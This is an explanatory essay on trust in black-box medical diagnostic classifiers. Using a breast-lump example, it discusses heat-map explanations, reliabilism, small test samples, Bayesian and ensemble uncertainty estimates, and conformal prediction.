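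This is a strict measure. If one network's pixel values were all slightly larger than another's, the classifier could separate them even though a radiologist would see the same heat map, so a score of 0.33 doesn't show how often the highlighted region moved. But when Watson and colleagues mapped the differences on a few X-rays, some lay over the lungs and heart and others in the background, where no disease could be. On images of handwritten digits, they also report a consistency of between 0 and 0.22 for their networks and 0.94 for support vector machines, whose training depends much less on chance.

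Watson and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the networks rather than the explanation methods. They compared networks trained on digits from different random seeds, using a measure that ignores the order of the units. The final layers were similar but the earlier ones were not, so the networks produced similar outputs through different intermediate computations.

The explanation methods also have faults. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, cites an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which heat maps often stayed the same after the researchers replaced a trained network with an untrained one. A map that does not depend on what the network learned cannot explain its diagnosis. Grote adds that even a good map shows clinicians where to look but does not identify what is there.

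### Is an unexplained 0.80 evidence?

Suppose the radiologist thinks the woman's lump is benign, but the classifier gives it a score of 0.80 for malignancy. If a colleague had disagreed with her, she could have asked what he had noticed. *Uncertainty, Evidence, and the Integration of Machine Learning into Medical Practice* (Grote and Berens, 2023) discusses several reasons clinicians find algorithmic evidence hard to assess: nobody fully understands the theory of deep learning, the individual decisions are opaque, the models have known vulnerabilities, and the medical data behind them may be poor. The radiologist, already uncertain about the lump, is now also uncertain about how much weight to give the 0.80.

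Heinrichs and Eickhoff argue that the problem goes beyond confidence. In their example, an algorithm indicates a high risk of Parkinson's disease, but the MRI scans, laboratory tests and clinical history do not support it. The doctor knows how those findings relate to one another. For instance, a certain history may lead her to expect a certain scan. But she doesn't know how the algorithm's output relates to any of them, so she cannot tell whether the results really conflict or which one to discard. They call such an output an "inferential vagrant", meaning that it looks like a premise for further reasoning but nobody can give reasons for it or take responsibility for it.

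They do not want hospitals to reject machine learning. They expect it to play a role like that of laboratory tests, and want regulators to require some degree of explanation before approving it.

Doctors can combine laboratory test results by arithmetic alone, which suggests they could use a classifier's results the same way without knowing how it works. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of cancers and 20% of benign lumps. A flag then multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. If the radiologist's own reading put the woman's risk at 10%, or odds of 1:9, the flag raises the odds to 4.5:9, a risk of 33%.

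But the arithmetic assumes that, among women with the same diagnosis, the classifier's result is unrelated to the radiologist's. If both rely on the jagged margin, multiplying by 4.5 counts the margin twice. So Heinrichs and Eickhoff are right that a good record doesn't by itself settle how much weight to give an output against other evidence. One remedy is to explain the output. Another is to measure how often women have cancer at each combination of radiologist's reading and classifier's score, though a clinic with 500 patients can't divide them into many groups.

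### The case for tested reliability

According to Grote, the philosopher Alex John London holds that accuracy matters more than explanation and that hospitals should evaluate machine learning as they evaluate other medical interventions, preferably in randomised trials. Doctors often use treatments that work without knowing why, and they prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they understood its mechanism. They have also harmed patients by acting on convincing but false explanations. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would make recurrence less likely, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

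Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, add that explanation tools only move the problem of trust to another algorithm. A doctor has no reason to believe a heat map until somebody has shown that the tool that produced it works. The unstable and insensitive heat maps described above give this argument some support.

Durán and Jongsma defend *computational reliabilism*, the view that people may believe an algorithm's results if the process behind them yields trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show this:

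- tests against known solutions and real data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of it
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- the judgement of experts

They would count transparency as a further indicator, but not as sufficient.

A doctor can justifiably believe an algorithm's output and still have to decide what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in a preterm baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both may trust the algorithm completely, and both are acting for the sake of safety. Funer (2022), in *Accuracy and Interpretability*, argues that accuracy is enough for some clinical decisions, while others involve value judgements that require insight into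 how the algorithm produced its output. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons to fear such algorithms.

Grote objects that computational reliabilism is too vague to apply. It sets no minimum for accuracy or robustness. Its formal definition only requires a reliable system to be right more often than an unreliable one, so a model slightly better than a bad predecessor could count as reliable.

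### What 25 cancers can show

Reliabilists ask for evidence of reliability instead of understanding, but a small sample provides little. The breast clinic's 500 images leave 75 for testing, about 25 of them malignant. If the classifier finds 23 of the 25 cancers, its sensitivity is 92%, with an exact 95% interval from 74% to 99%. Even if it found all 25, the lower limit would be only 86%. To show by the same method that sensitivity is at least 95%, the developers would need to test the classifier on 72 cancers and have it find them all. Collecting that many cancers would take about 216 test images at this clinic, where a third of lesions are malignant, or about 7,200 women in a screening programme where 1% have cancer.

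Durán and Jongsma's other indicators don't supply the missing evidence. Retraining with new seeds is a kind of robustness analysis, and Lockfisch and colleagues' breast networks often gave different diagnoses after it. A new classifier has no history of use. Experts can compare its outputs with their own readings, but they cannot judge how the classifier produced those outputs. For rare tumours there may be no evidence at all. The BrEaST collection, for example, has only one lymphoma, which can be in the training set or the test set but not both.

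The 92% is also an average over the test images. If retrained networks split 30 to 20 on lumps like the woman's, the classifier is probably right less often about such lumps, and a separate estimate of its accuracy on them would have to come from only some of the 75 images. More generally, Grote argues that a model's overall performance may not establish its reliability in an individual case.

Grote prefers models that are interpretable by design, and small samples strengthen the case for them. Heinrichs and Eickhoff point out that complex methods outperform simple ones only when the training sample is large enough, which in medicine it often isn't. With 100 patients, linear methods also did better than deep learning in the stroke data. A small clinic may therefore lose little or no accuracy by choosing a regression over a deep network.

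Doctors can also check a regression against knowledge from outside the sample. A radiologist who has seen hundreds of cancers can reject an odds ratio of 0.4 for jagged margins because it links them to lower odds of cancer. A similar fault in a network could be detected only through errors on 75 test images. Checking coefficients this way works only when doctors already know how a feature relates to the disease, and a plausible coefficient can still be wrong.

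Before a regression can be used on images, somebody has to record the findings in them, and Grote doubts that regressions or decision trees can match the best networks. A compromise is to build some interpretability into the network. Grote's main example is a mammogram classifier by Barnett and colleagues that compares parts of a new image with typical lesion margins, which it learned partly from radiologists' markings. Its AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote notes that it is unclear how the classifier compares with an unconstrained network, so the effect of the added interpretability on performance is unknown.

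### Testing a classifier like a drug

The reliabilist's best answer is that developers can test a model on far more patients than they used to build it. The clinic could train its classifier on 500 images, fix the weights, and compare its scores with the eventual diagnoses of the next 5,000 women. Ratti and Zuchowski cite a larger test in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, a trial that randomly assigned 80,033 women in breast screening either to two human readers or to one human reader and an AI system. Early results showed similar cancer detection in the two groups and a significantly lower workload with AI. Such evidence doesn't require anyone to interpret the weights. The answer fails for rare diseases, which have too few patients for a large test set.

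Ratti and Zuchowski also give a more careful account of drug testing. Drawing on work by Kimmelman and London, they argue that it mainly produces information about the conditions in which a drug helps: the dose and timing, the patients who benefit, the outcomes to expect, and the limits beyond which the drug is no longer useful. A doctor then judges whether a particular patient falls within those limits.

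They propose a similar record for machine learning. It would list the system's purpose, its intended users, the hardware and input data they should use, and how well it performed and by what measures. They present this as a research strategy inspired by drug testing, and do not claim that randomised trials must work for AI as they do for drugs.

For the breast classifier, the record would list the scanners, the women's ages and the types of lesion in the tests. A doctor whose patient fell outside these groups would know to give the 0.80 little weight. This helps with small samples, because the developers can limit their claim of reliability to the kinds of patients they have tested. But showing a sensitivity of 95% for even one scanner and one age group still takes 72 cancers from that group.

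Grote doubts that evidence about machine learning applies to new settings as well as evidence about drugs does. The results of a drug trial often apply elsewhere if the trial included the relevant groups of patients, whereas a classifier can fail in another hospital in the same city. In Thailand, a classifier for diabetic eye disease could not grade many images from one hospital because of poor lighting, although it had outperformed specialists during development. The hospital could have anticipated this problem from a record of tested conditions only if somebody had thought to include lighting.

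When developers retrain a classifier on a few more patients, its weights change, and so can individual diagnoses, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same from one batch to the next. A trial of the old version would still give some evidence about the new version's average accuracy, but not about which women it would misdiagnose. A hospital that relies on trial evidence should keep the exact weights that the trial tested, or test the new ones before using them.

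## How can uncertainty about parameters and hyperparameters be computed?

A trial can show how often a model with one fixed set of weights is right, but not whether another set that fits the 500 training images just as well would give the woman with the breast lump a probability other than 0.80. To find out, developers have to compute her probability with many sets of weights. Bayesian statistics provides a rule for choosing the sets and deciding how much each should count.

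### The Bayesian ideal

Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, apply the rule to MRI scans of gliomas, a type of brain tumour. Before training, the developers state a *prior*, a distribution that gives every possible setting of the weights a plausibility. Bayes' theorem combines it with the training data to give a *posterior*:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) × p(w) / p(D)

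The prediction for a new patient is an average over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| w | One complete setting of all the weights |
| D | The training images and their diagnoses |
| p(w) | The prior plausibility of that setting |
| p(D \| w) | The likelihood: how probable the recorded diagnoses are if w is right |
| p(D) | The likelihood averaged over the prior, which makes the posterior add up to 1 |
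| p(w \| D) | The posterior plausibility of w |
| x and y | The new patient's image and her diagnosis |
| p(y \| x, w) | The probability of that diagnosis from a network with weights w |

The integral sign stands for a sum over every possible w.

In the toy classifier from earlier, the weights a (for a jagged margin) and b (for a dark shadow) fitted the training images whenever they added up to 3, because every image had both features or neither. If the prior gives a probability of one third to each of the settings (3, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 3), the posterior does too, because all three fit equally well. For a woman with a jagged margin and no shadow, the three settings give probabilities of 0.82, 0.50 and 0.18, so the posterior average is 0.50.

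If the developers add one training image of a cancer with a jagged margin and no shadow, the likelihoods of that image are again 0.82, 0.50 and 0.18. The posterior shifts to about 55%, 33% and 12%, and the woman's average rises to a little over 0.63. Adding a thousand images with both features or neither instead would have left her average at 0.50.

With three settings the sum takes seconds, but a real network has far too many. Ten candidate values for each of the 33,841 weights in Miller and Blume's network would give a number of settings with 33,842 digits, and p(D) requires the likelihood of every one. No formula gives the integral either. Developers therefore obtain a manageable number of settings, T, and average their predictions:

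p(y | x, D) ≈ [p(y | x, w₁) + … + p(y | x, w_T)] / T

Four common methods differ in how they obtain w₁ to w_T.

| Method | What varies | Main cost | Hyperparameter it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units the network leaves out | One training run, then dozens of passes per patient | Dropout rate |
| Deep ensemble | Starting weights, image order and other chance elements | One training run per member | Number of members |
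| Laplace approximation | The weights around one trained solution | One training run and a large matrix | Prior width |
| Variational network | Every weight, within a learned width | Two learned numbers per weight, then repeated passes per patient | Prior width and the shape of the distributions |

### Monte Carlo dropout

Developers normally use dropout, the random switching-off of units, only during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on for predictions as well:

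1. Train the network with a fixed dropout rate.
2. Run the woman's image through the network with dropout on, so that some units contribute nothing.
3. Repeat this with a new random selection of units each time.
4. Use the average as her probability and the spread as a measure of parameter uncertainty.

In the glioma study, the average uncertainty levelled off after 20 to 30 passes, so Mosquera Rojas and colleagues used 30. The dropout rate is harder to choose because it directly affects the spread. Suppose the woman's raw score of 1.39 is the sum of ten equal contributions of 0.139, and the software scales up the surviving ones to keep the average the same. With a dropout rate r, the standard deviation of her score is

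0.139 × √(10 × r / (1 − r))

This is 0.15 at a rate of 0.1 and 0.44 at a rate of 0.5, three times as much with the same weights. The number of training patients doesn't appear in the formula, although it can affect the weights. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues tried nine rates from 0.2 to 0.6 and found that uncertainty generally rose in proportion to the rate. They chose 0.25 as a compromise between performance and calibration, apparently using results on the same test patients as in the rest of the study.

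Other developers choose the dropout rate in different ways. *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, a study of head and neck cancer, tried five rates and kept the one with the highest AUC in the validation group. This is a sensible way to choose a classifier, but AUC doesn't measure whether the spread around each score is right. *Leveraging deep learning to infer continuous predictions from ordinal labels* used rates of 0.1 and 0.2, based on experiments and earlier papers. Keerthana and Hussain (2026), in *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, fixed the rate at 0.3 without tuning it.

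### Deep ensembles

For a deep ensemble, developers train the same architecture on the same data several times with different random seeds and average the networks' predictions. The glioma study trained five networks, and the head and neck study trained ten. *UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, notes that this method needs no special layers or loss function. The networks can also reach different minima of the loss because each starts from different weights.

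It is less clear whether an ensemble is Bayesian. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, describe the members as samples from an approximate posterior. But an ensemble's developers never state a prior, and training is not guaranteed to end in each valley of the loss function as often as the posterior would require. An ensemble of five may also miss a valley that matters for a particular patient's diagnosis.

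### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from one trained network and estimates how far its weights could move before the fit became clearly worse:

1. Train the network with a penalty on large weights, which corresponds to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero.
2. Measure how sharply the loss curves upwards around the solution.
3. Replace the posterior with a bell curve centred on the solution, narrow in steep directions and wide in flat ones.
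4. Draw weights from this curve and average their predictions.

For a single weight, the width of the curve is

standard deviation = 1 / √(c + 1/s²)

where c is the curvature that comes from the data and s is the width of the prior. In the regression with the jagged margin, the coefficient had a standard error of 0.30, which corresponds to a curvature of 1 / 0.30² ≈ 11.1. A prior of width 1 barely changes this, reducing the standard deviation to 0.29. If the data do not constrain a weight at all, c is zero and the standard deviation is simply s.

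With many weights, the curvature becomes a matrix closely related to the one in the sample-size formula for regression, which had no inverse with 500 patients and 33,841 weights. The prior makes the curvature matrix invertible by adding a positive amount to every diagonal entry. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) describes this as natural regularization. The matrix still has about 1.1 billion entries, so developers usually keep only some of them, such as the diagonal or the entries for the last layer. The method also describes only the valley where training ended.

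### Variational networks

A variational network learns a bell curve for each weight, with a mean and a width, instead of a single number. At each training step, the program draws weights from the curves, computes the loss, and adjusts the means and widths to reduce

total loss over the training patients + divergence of the curves from the prior

The first term grows with the number of patients and the second doesn't, so the prior has more influence in a small sample.

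Developers usually let each weight vary independently, which can make the uncertainty much too small. Suppose the toy classifier's training images put a + b at 3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the prior has width 1. The full posterior allows a wide range of values for a, as long as b falls when a rises. For a woman with only the jagged margin, it gives a 95% range of about 0.2 to 0.8 for the predicted probability. Independent distributions can't represent this trade-off. If they were wide, a high a would often come with a high b and spoil the fit, so they have to be narrow, and her range shrinks to roughly 0.35 to 0.65.

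### What medicine has used

Monte Carlo dropout was the most common method in the 30 studies that Loftus, Shickel and colleagues reviewed in *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* (2022). Twenty-four of these studies used medical images. One study used knee scans from 19 patients, while another used about a million brain images. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues cite a later review of 218 imaging papers, in which dropout was again the most common method, followed by deep ensembles.

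In their review, Loftus and colleagues conclude that dropout estimates uncertainty accurately for medical images. Much of their evidence is indirect, such as correlations between uncertainty and error, which can exist even if every uncertainty estimate is half as large as it should be. They also found that few studies used learning curves, which are directly relevant to small samples because they show how a model changes as developers add training patients.

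More methods were available by 2025. In their survey, Lechuga López and colleagues compare seven, including Gaussian processes and *evidential deep learning*. Gaussian processes give well-calibrated estimates but do not scale well to large datasets. In evidential deep learning, one network directly outputs a distribution over the possible probabilities. This method requires only one pass per patient and is now widely used in medical imaging, but it can be overconfident without suitable penalties in training. The researchers consider Bayesian networks well suited to images and deep ensembles more effective for health records. They note that dropout requires less computation than a full Bayesian network but may not capture all the uncertainty.

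### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Each of the sampling methods gives several probabilities for the same patient. Developers commonly summarise them with *entropy*, which measures how open a diagnosis is. For a yes-or-no diagnosis with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It is 0 bits when the diagnosis is certain and 1 bit at 0.5. Let p_tc be the probability that member t gives to diagnosis c, and let p̄_c be the average over the T members. The total entropy is that of the average:

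H(p̄) = −Σ_c p̄_c log₂ p̄_c

Since p̄_c is the average of the p_tc, this equals

−(1/T) Σ_t Σ_c p_tc log₂ p̄_c

Writing log₂ p̄_c as log₂ p_tc − log₂ (p_tc / p̄_c) splits it into two terms:

H(p̄) = (1/T) Σ_t H(p_t) + (1/T) Σ_t Σ_c p_tc log₂ (p_tc / p̄_c)

The first term is the *expected entropy*, the average of the members' own entropies, which researchers use to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the *mutual information* between the diagnosis and the weights, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information measures how much one would expect to learn about the diagnosis by finding out which member had the right weights. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when all the members give the same probabilities.

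Take two patients who both average 0.5. Every member gives patient A 0.5, while half the members give patient B 0.05 and the other half 0.95. Each of patient B's members has an entropy of

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected entropy | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |

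If an ensemble separates ambiguity in the image from uncertainty about the parameters as intended, a patient needs another test when every network's prediction for her image is uncertain. When the networks are each nearly certain but predict different diagnoses, the clinic should distrust the model on that image.

Most patients fall between these extremes. In the bootstrap example, the five rebuilt classifiers gave the woman with the breast lump probabilities of 0.91, 0.85, 0.74, 0.62 and 0.25. The total entropy is 0.91 bits, of which 0.73 is expected entropy and 0.18 is mutual information. A developer who saw only that mutual information was a fifth of the total might dismiss the disagreement, although the clinic would have sent her home without a biopsy if it had used one of the five models. Entropy doesn't depend on the clinic's threshold, so the developer should also look at the five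 probabilities.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses variance instead:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_t(1 − p_t) + variance of p_t

For patient B, this gives 0.25 = 0.0475 + 0.2025. The second term is easier to interpret than a value in bits because its square root, 0.45, is the standard deviation of the members' probabilities.

### What an ensemble over seeds leaves out

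All members of an ordinary deep ensemble learn from the same patients and use the same hyperparameters. Jiménez and colleagues split the variance of a prediction into two parts to show what follows:

total variance = average variance between seeds within a dataset + variance between datasets of the seed-averaged prediction

An ensemble trained on one dataset estimates only the variation between random seeds. Adding members makes that estimate more precise, but even an infinite ensemble can't show how the network would differ if it were trained on another 500 women. In a simulation, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. A ten-member ensemble underestimated the true spread across datasets and seeds, as did the other methods they tested.

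Jain and Bates used real data to compare the part of the mutual information due to resampling the training set with the part due to random seeds. They randomly reweighted each training set up to 25 times, as a bootstrap does, and trained an ensemble on each version.

| Task | Training examples | Resampling part divided by seed part |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.66 |
| Everyday photographs, 10 classes | 50,000 | 0.11 |
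| News articles | 120,000 | 0.37 |
| Everyday photographs, 1,000 classes | 1.28 million | 0.30 |

The seeds contributed more in every case, and Jain and Bates suggest that developers may gain more from a larger ensemble than from more data. That advice is doubtful for a small clinic, because the training data's contribution relative to the seeds' was highest for skin lesions, the only medical task and the smallest dataset. An ensemble over seeds would miss about 40% of the combined amount in that task (0.66 / 1.66). In Miller and Blume's simulation with 500 patients, changing the training sample affected predictions much more than changing the seed.

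This could be because Miller and Blume drew new patients, while Jain and Bates reweighted the same 900 images and trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed pretrained network. Jiménez and colleagues found that bootstrapped ensembles also underestimate the full spread. Jain and Bates acknowledge that their theory holds only for large samples, so it cannot settle the question for small ones.

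Hyperparameters add variation of their own. Suppose three learning rates do equally well in validation, and ensembles trained at each rate give a woman average probabilities of 0.80, 0.76 and 0.24. Suppose also that the standard deviation between seeds is 0.05 at every rate. An ensemble that uses only the first rate gives 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Across all three rates, her average is 0.60 and the standard deviation is

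√(0.05² + 0.255²) ≈ 0.26

where 0.255 is the standard deviation of the three averages.

### Three ways to include hyperparameters

The simplest way is to give the members of an ensemble different settings. *Band-Gap Regression with Architecture-Optimized Message-Passing Neural Networks*, a study in materials science, searched many architectures, kept the ten best and used the standard deviation of their predictions. In medicine, *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* describes an ensemble of three networks with different dropout and pooling layers, though its developers varied these to reduce overfitting. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of retinal screening, changed the starting weights and the split between training and validation images. These changes capture some sampling uncertainty, but all five members shared a frozen pretrained network and differed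 only in the final classifier.

Keeping the ten best hyperparameter settings works poorly when the validation set has only 50 patients, because luck partly determines which ones score best. Developers could instead keep every setting whose score they cannot reliably distinguish from the best score. They would still have to decide how much weight to give each setting.

A prior on the settings answers that in principle. If h is a setting, then

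p(y | x, D) = Σ_h p(h | D) × p(y | x, D, h)

The weight p(h | D) is proportional to the prior plausibility of h times p(D | h), the probability of the training data under that setting. For a network, p(D | h) is the same kind of quantity that made the exact posterior impossible to compute, so it must also be approximated.

In *From Uncertainty to Trust*, Azam, Razzak and colleagues (2024) put a prior on the dropout probability in a classifier for medical text. Two of their datasets were very small, one with 152 training notes and the other with 100 cases in total. The prior is a beta distribution, which acts like a record of imaginary successes and failures. They update it with the formula for coin tosses, but clinical notes are not observations of how often a network should drop its units, so it is unclear what the patients' data contribute to the estimated dropout rate.

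The third way is to repeat the whole procedure, including the hyperparameter search, on each bootstrap sample. This captures the uncertainty from the sample, settings and seed together, but it takes many training runs. A search over 20 settings with five-fold cross-validation takes 101 runs, counting the final model. Repeating it on 200 bootstrap samples takes 20,200 runs, or about nine months at 20 minutes each.

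A small team could compromise by training 20 networks, each with its own bootstrap sample, random seed and hyperparameter setting drawn at random from a list of reasonable ones. That takes less than seven hours at the same speed. The spread of the networks' predictions reflects all three sources of variation, though 20 networks are too few to show how much each contributes.

### With few patients, the prior can decide

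Data from 500 patients cannot determine the tens of thousands of weights in a Bayesian network, so for some patients the stated uncertainty mostly reflects the prior. In Miller and Blume's larger network, 500 yes-or-no diagnoses can constrain at most 500 of the 33,841 directions in which the weights can move around a solution. In the remaining directions, more than 98% of the total, the Laplace approximation returns the width of the prior.

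Those directions may hardly affect the prediction for a patient who resembles the training patients. In the toy classifier, a lump with both features gets almost the same probability anywhere on the ridge. But for a woman whose lump has only the jagged margin, the prediction depends on the prior. If the data fix a + b at 3 and both weights have a bell-shaped prior of width s, a has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of s / √2. Her average predicted probability is 0.50 for any s, but its 95% range depends on s.

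| Prior width | Range of her probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.06 to 0.94 |

More patients with both features or neither would not narrow any of these ranges.

It is also hard to choose the right width for the prior. A cardiologist may know roughly how much smoking raises the risk of a heart attack, but nobody knows how large a weight in the third layer should be. *laplax* (2025), which presents software for the Laplace approximation, calls it virtually impossible to formulate a good prior on such weights. A very wide prior is vague about the weights, but it makes extremely confident predictions likely. With a width of 10 in the toy classifier, before any training, there is a 65% chance that a woman with only a jagged margin gets a probability below 1% or above 99%.

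The best reply is that leaving out the prior does not remove the assumption. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) treats a prior and a penalty on large weights as two views of the same thing. The most plausible weights under the posterior are those that minimise

loss + λR(w)

where R(w) is the penalty and λ its strength. A developer who uses the common squared penalty has already chosen a bell-shaped prior, whether or not she calls it one. The architecture matters as well: *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) notes that changing only the operation inside the units changes which functions the same weights produce. Stating a prior at least lets others question it, and the developers can repeat the analysis with half and twice the width. If the woman's range changes as much as in the table, they should report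 that the data do not settle her diagnosis.

### Priors over functions

Developers can also state the prior in terms of predictions, which people can understand. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) explains that any prior on the weights, together with the architecture, implies a prior over functions, which are the possible ways of turning an input into an output. Developers can start with the functions they consider reasonable and work backwards to a prior on the weights.

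Developers usually describe their prior assumptions about a network's outputs with a *Gaussian process*, a distribution over functions in which similar inputs get similar outputs. They choose how similar the outputs should be and how quickly the outputs may change. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) adjusts both the prior on the weights and the operation each unit performs until an untrained shallow, wide network behaves like the chosen process. The *laplax* software includes a version of the Laplace approximation that places the Gaussian process directly on the network's outputs, so developers don't have to specify a prior on each weight.

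For the breast clinic, such a prior could express the belief that a slight change in the ultrasound machine's gain should hardly change the probability of cancer. Similarity is hard to define for images, because two scans of the same lump can differ in most of their pixels, while a benign and a malignant lump may differ only along a short stretch of margin. According to the *laplax* paper, function priors are especially useful in scientific problems where much is known in advance, for example that a quantity repeats at regular intervals. Such precise knowledge is rarely available for diagnosis from an image, so these priors are easier to interpret than to specify for the clinic.

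### Can the split be trusted?

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also difficult to separate. In the glioma study, raising the dropout rate increased the estimates of both. Aleatoric uncertainty should depend on the patients and the scans, not on the dropout rate, so the expected entropy used to estimate it must also reflect the state of the network.

Studies of ordinary photographs suggest that estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are often correlated. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a benchmark in which their rank correlation was at least 0.88 on one common dataset. Correlation alone doesn't prove that a method fails to separate the two, because rare images may also be ambiguous. A stricter test changes one kind of uncertainty and checks whether the estimate of the other stays the same, and no current method fully passes it. In one comparison, the epistemic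 estimate had a correlation of 0.985 with the true aleatoric uncertainty in a pretrained network, compared with 0.312 in a network trained from scratch. This is worrying for small medical datasets, where developers often rely on pretraining.

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose et al., 2026) shows that a small ensemble cannot produce every combination of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty estimates. Suppose five members give a patient an average probability of 0.05. They disagree most when one member gives 0.25 and the other four give 0. The total entropy is then 0.29 bits, of which 0.16 is expected entropy (the aleatoric estimate) and 0.12 is mutual information (the epistemic estimate), so more than half the uncertainty still counts as aleatoric. With 20 members, the same average could come from one giving 1 and the rest 0,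 and all the uncertainty would then count as epistemic.

Larger networks tend to be more confident, so this limit applies to more patients. In Christensen and colleagues' experiments, the epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest models. It rose when they added networks to the ensemble, so a small epistemic share from five networks is not evidence that the model has learned enough.

The estimated uncertainty also depends on the method used to compute it. For the same task of outlining tumours in the same images, *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025) estimated an average mutual information of 0.002 with Monte Carlo dropout and 0.013 with a deep ensemble, more than six times as much.

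An ensemble's epistemic estimate can also miss an error that all the members share. Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble to fit a curve that had almost no noise in one region but was hard to learn there. The penalties used in training made every member miss the curve in the same way. Because the members agreed, the epistemic estimate was low, and the error was counted as noise in the data. A clinic using such an ensemble might order another test for a patient even though the error came from the model.

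To reduce the correlation between the two estimates, *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains them separately, using one part of a network to predict the model's errors and another to predict ambiguity in the labels. This substantially reduced the correlation on five benchmarks without harming the predictions. But the second part needs examples of ambiguity to learn from, such as cases that several people labelled differently. A dataset with one biopsy result per woman has no such examples, so the breast clinic would have to ask several radiologists to read each image.

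The split may also add little in practice. For one genetic marker in the glioma study, a misclassified patient had higher total uncertainty than a correctly classified one 84% of the time. With the epistemic part alone, this fell to 68%. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues conclude that the split can help interpret uncertainty but did not consistently help find errors.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend using several methods, checking for shared errors on held-out patients, and treating any epistemic estimate as a lower bound.

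## Can a prediction carry a guarantee if the model itself is not trusted?

Dropout, ensembles and Bayesian networks estimate uncertainty by varying the model, so they miss any error that all the variations share. *Conformal prediction* instead keeps the trained model fixed and measures how badly it fits patients it has never processed. Developers use those measurements to turn each new output into a prediction set, a list of diagnoses that contains the true one for, say, 90% of patients. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that this guarantee holds without any assumption about the model.

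### From a probability to a list

The simplest version is *split conformal prediction*. Suppose the breast clinic's developers set aside 50 of their 500 women, with one image each, before training starts. These women are the calibration patients. (Calibration here means setting a cutoff, not matching probabilities to observed frequencies.) The developers then follow four steps:

1. Train the network on the other women, with any hyperparameters.
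2. Give each calibration patient a misfit score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gave her true diagnosis. If the output is 0.80, a woman with cancer scores 0.20 and a woman with a benign lump scores 0.80.
3. Sort the 50 scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position 0.9 × (50 + 1) = 45.9, rounded up to 46. This score is the cutoff, q.
4. For a new patient, compute the misfit score of every possible diagnosis and list those that score q or lower.

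Suppose q is 0.60. For the woman with the output of 0.80, "malignant" scores 0.20 and "benign" scores 0.80, so her list contains only "malignant". The list for a woman with an output of 0.55 contains both diagnoses, because they score 0.45 and 0.55.

If q were 0.40, that second woman's list would be empty. This happens when a network is more accurate than the target requires, not because of a malfunction. If the network assigns more than half the probability to the true diagnosis in 95% of women, it can meet a 90% target without listing any diagnosis for the least clear cases. The developers can raise the target or send those women to a radiologist.

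### Why any network will do

The theorem has one assumption, that the calibration patients and the new patient are *exchangeable*, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Women drawn at random from the same population meet this condition. Then

P(the set contains the true diagnosis) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the share of misses the developers accept, here 0.1.

The proof needs only the ranks of the scores, and the network matters only as the fixed rule that produced them. When the misfit scores of all 51 women, each computed for her true diagnosis, are sorted from lowest to highest, the new woman's score is equally likely to be in any of the 51 positions because the women are exchangeable. Her set contains her true diagnosis if her score is among the lowest 46, which has a probability of 46/51, or 90.2%. Ties can only raise this probability.

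The guarantee therefore holds even with a bad learning rate, an unlucky seed or a training set full of duplicates. If a network is so badly tuned that it gives every woman a probability of 0.50 for each diagnosis, all the misfit scores are 0.50, so q is 0.50 and every woman gets both diagnoses. These sets always contain the correct diagnosis, but they are useless to a doctor. Bad hyperparameters make the sets rule out less, but they cannot lower the guaranteed coverage below 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider the choice of score the most important decision in practice, because a poor score also makes the sets too large.

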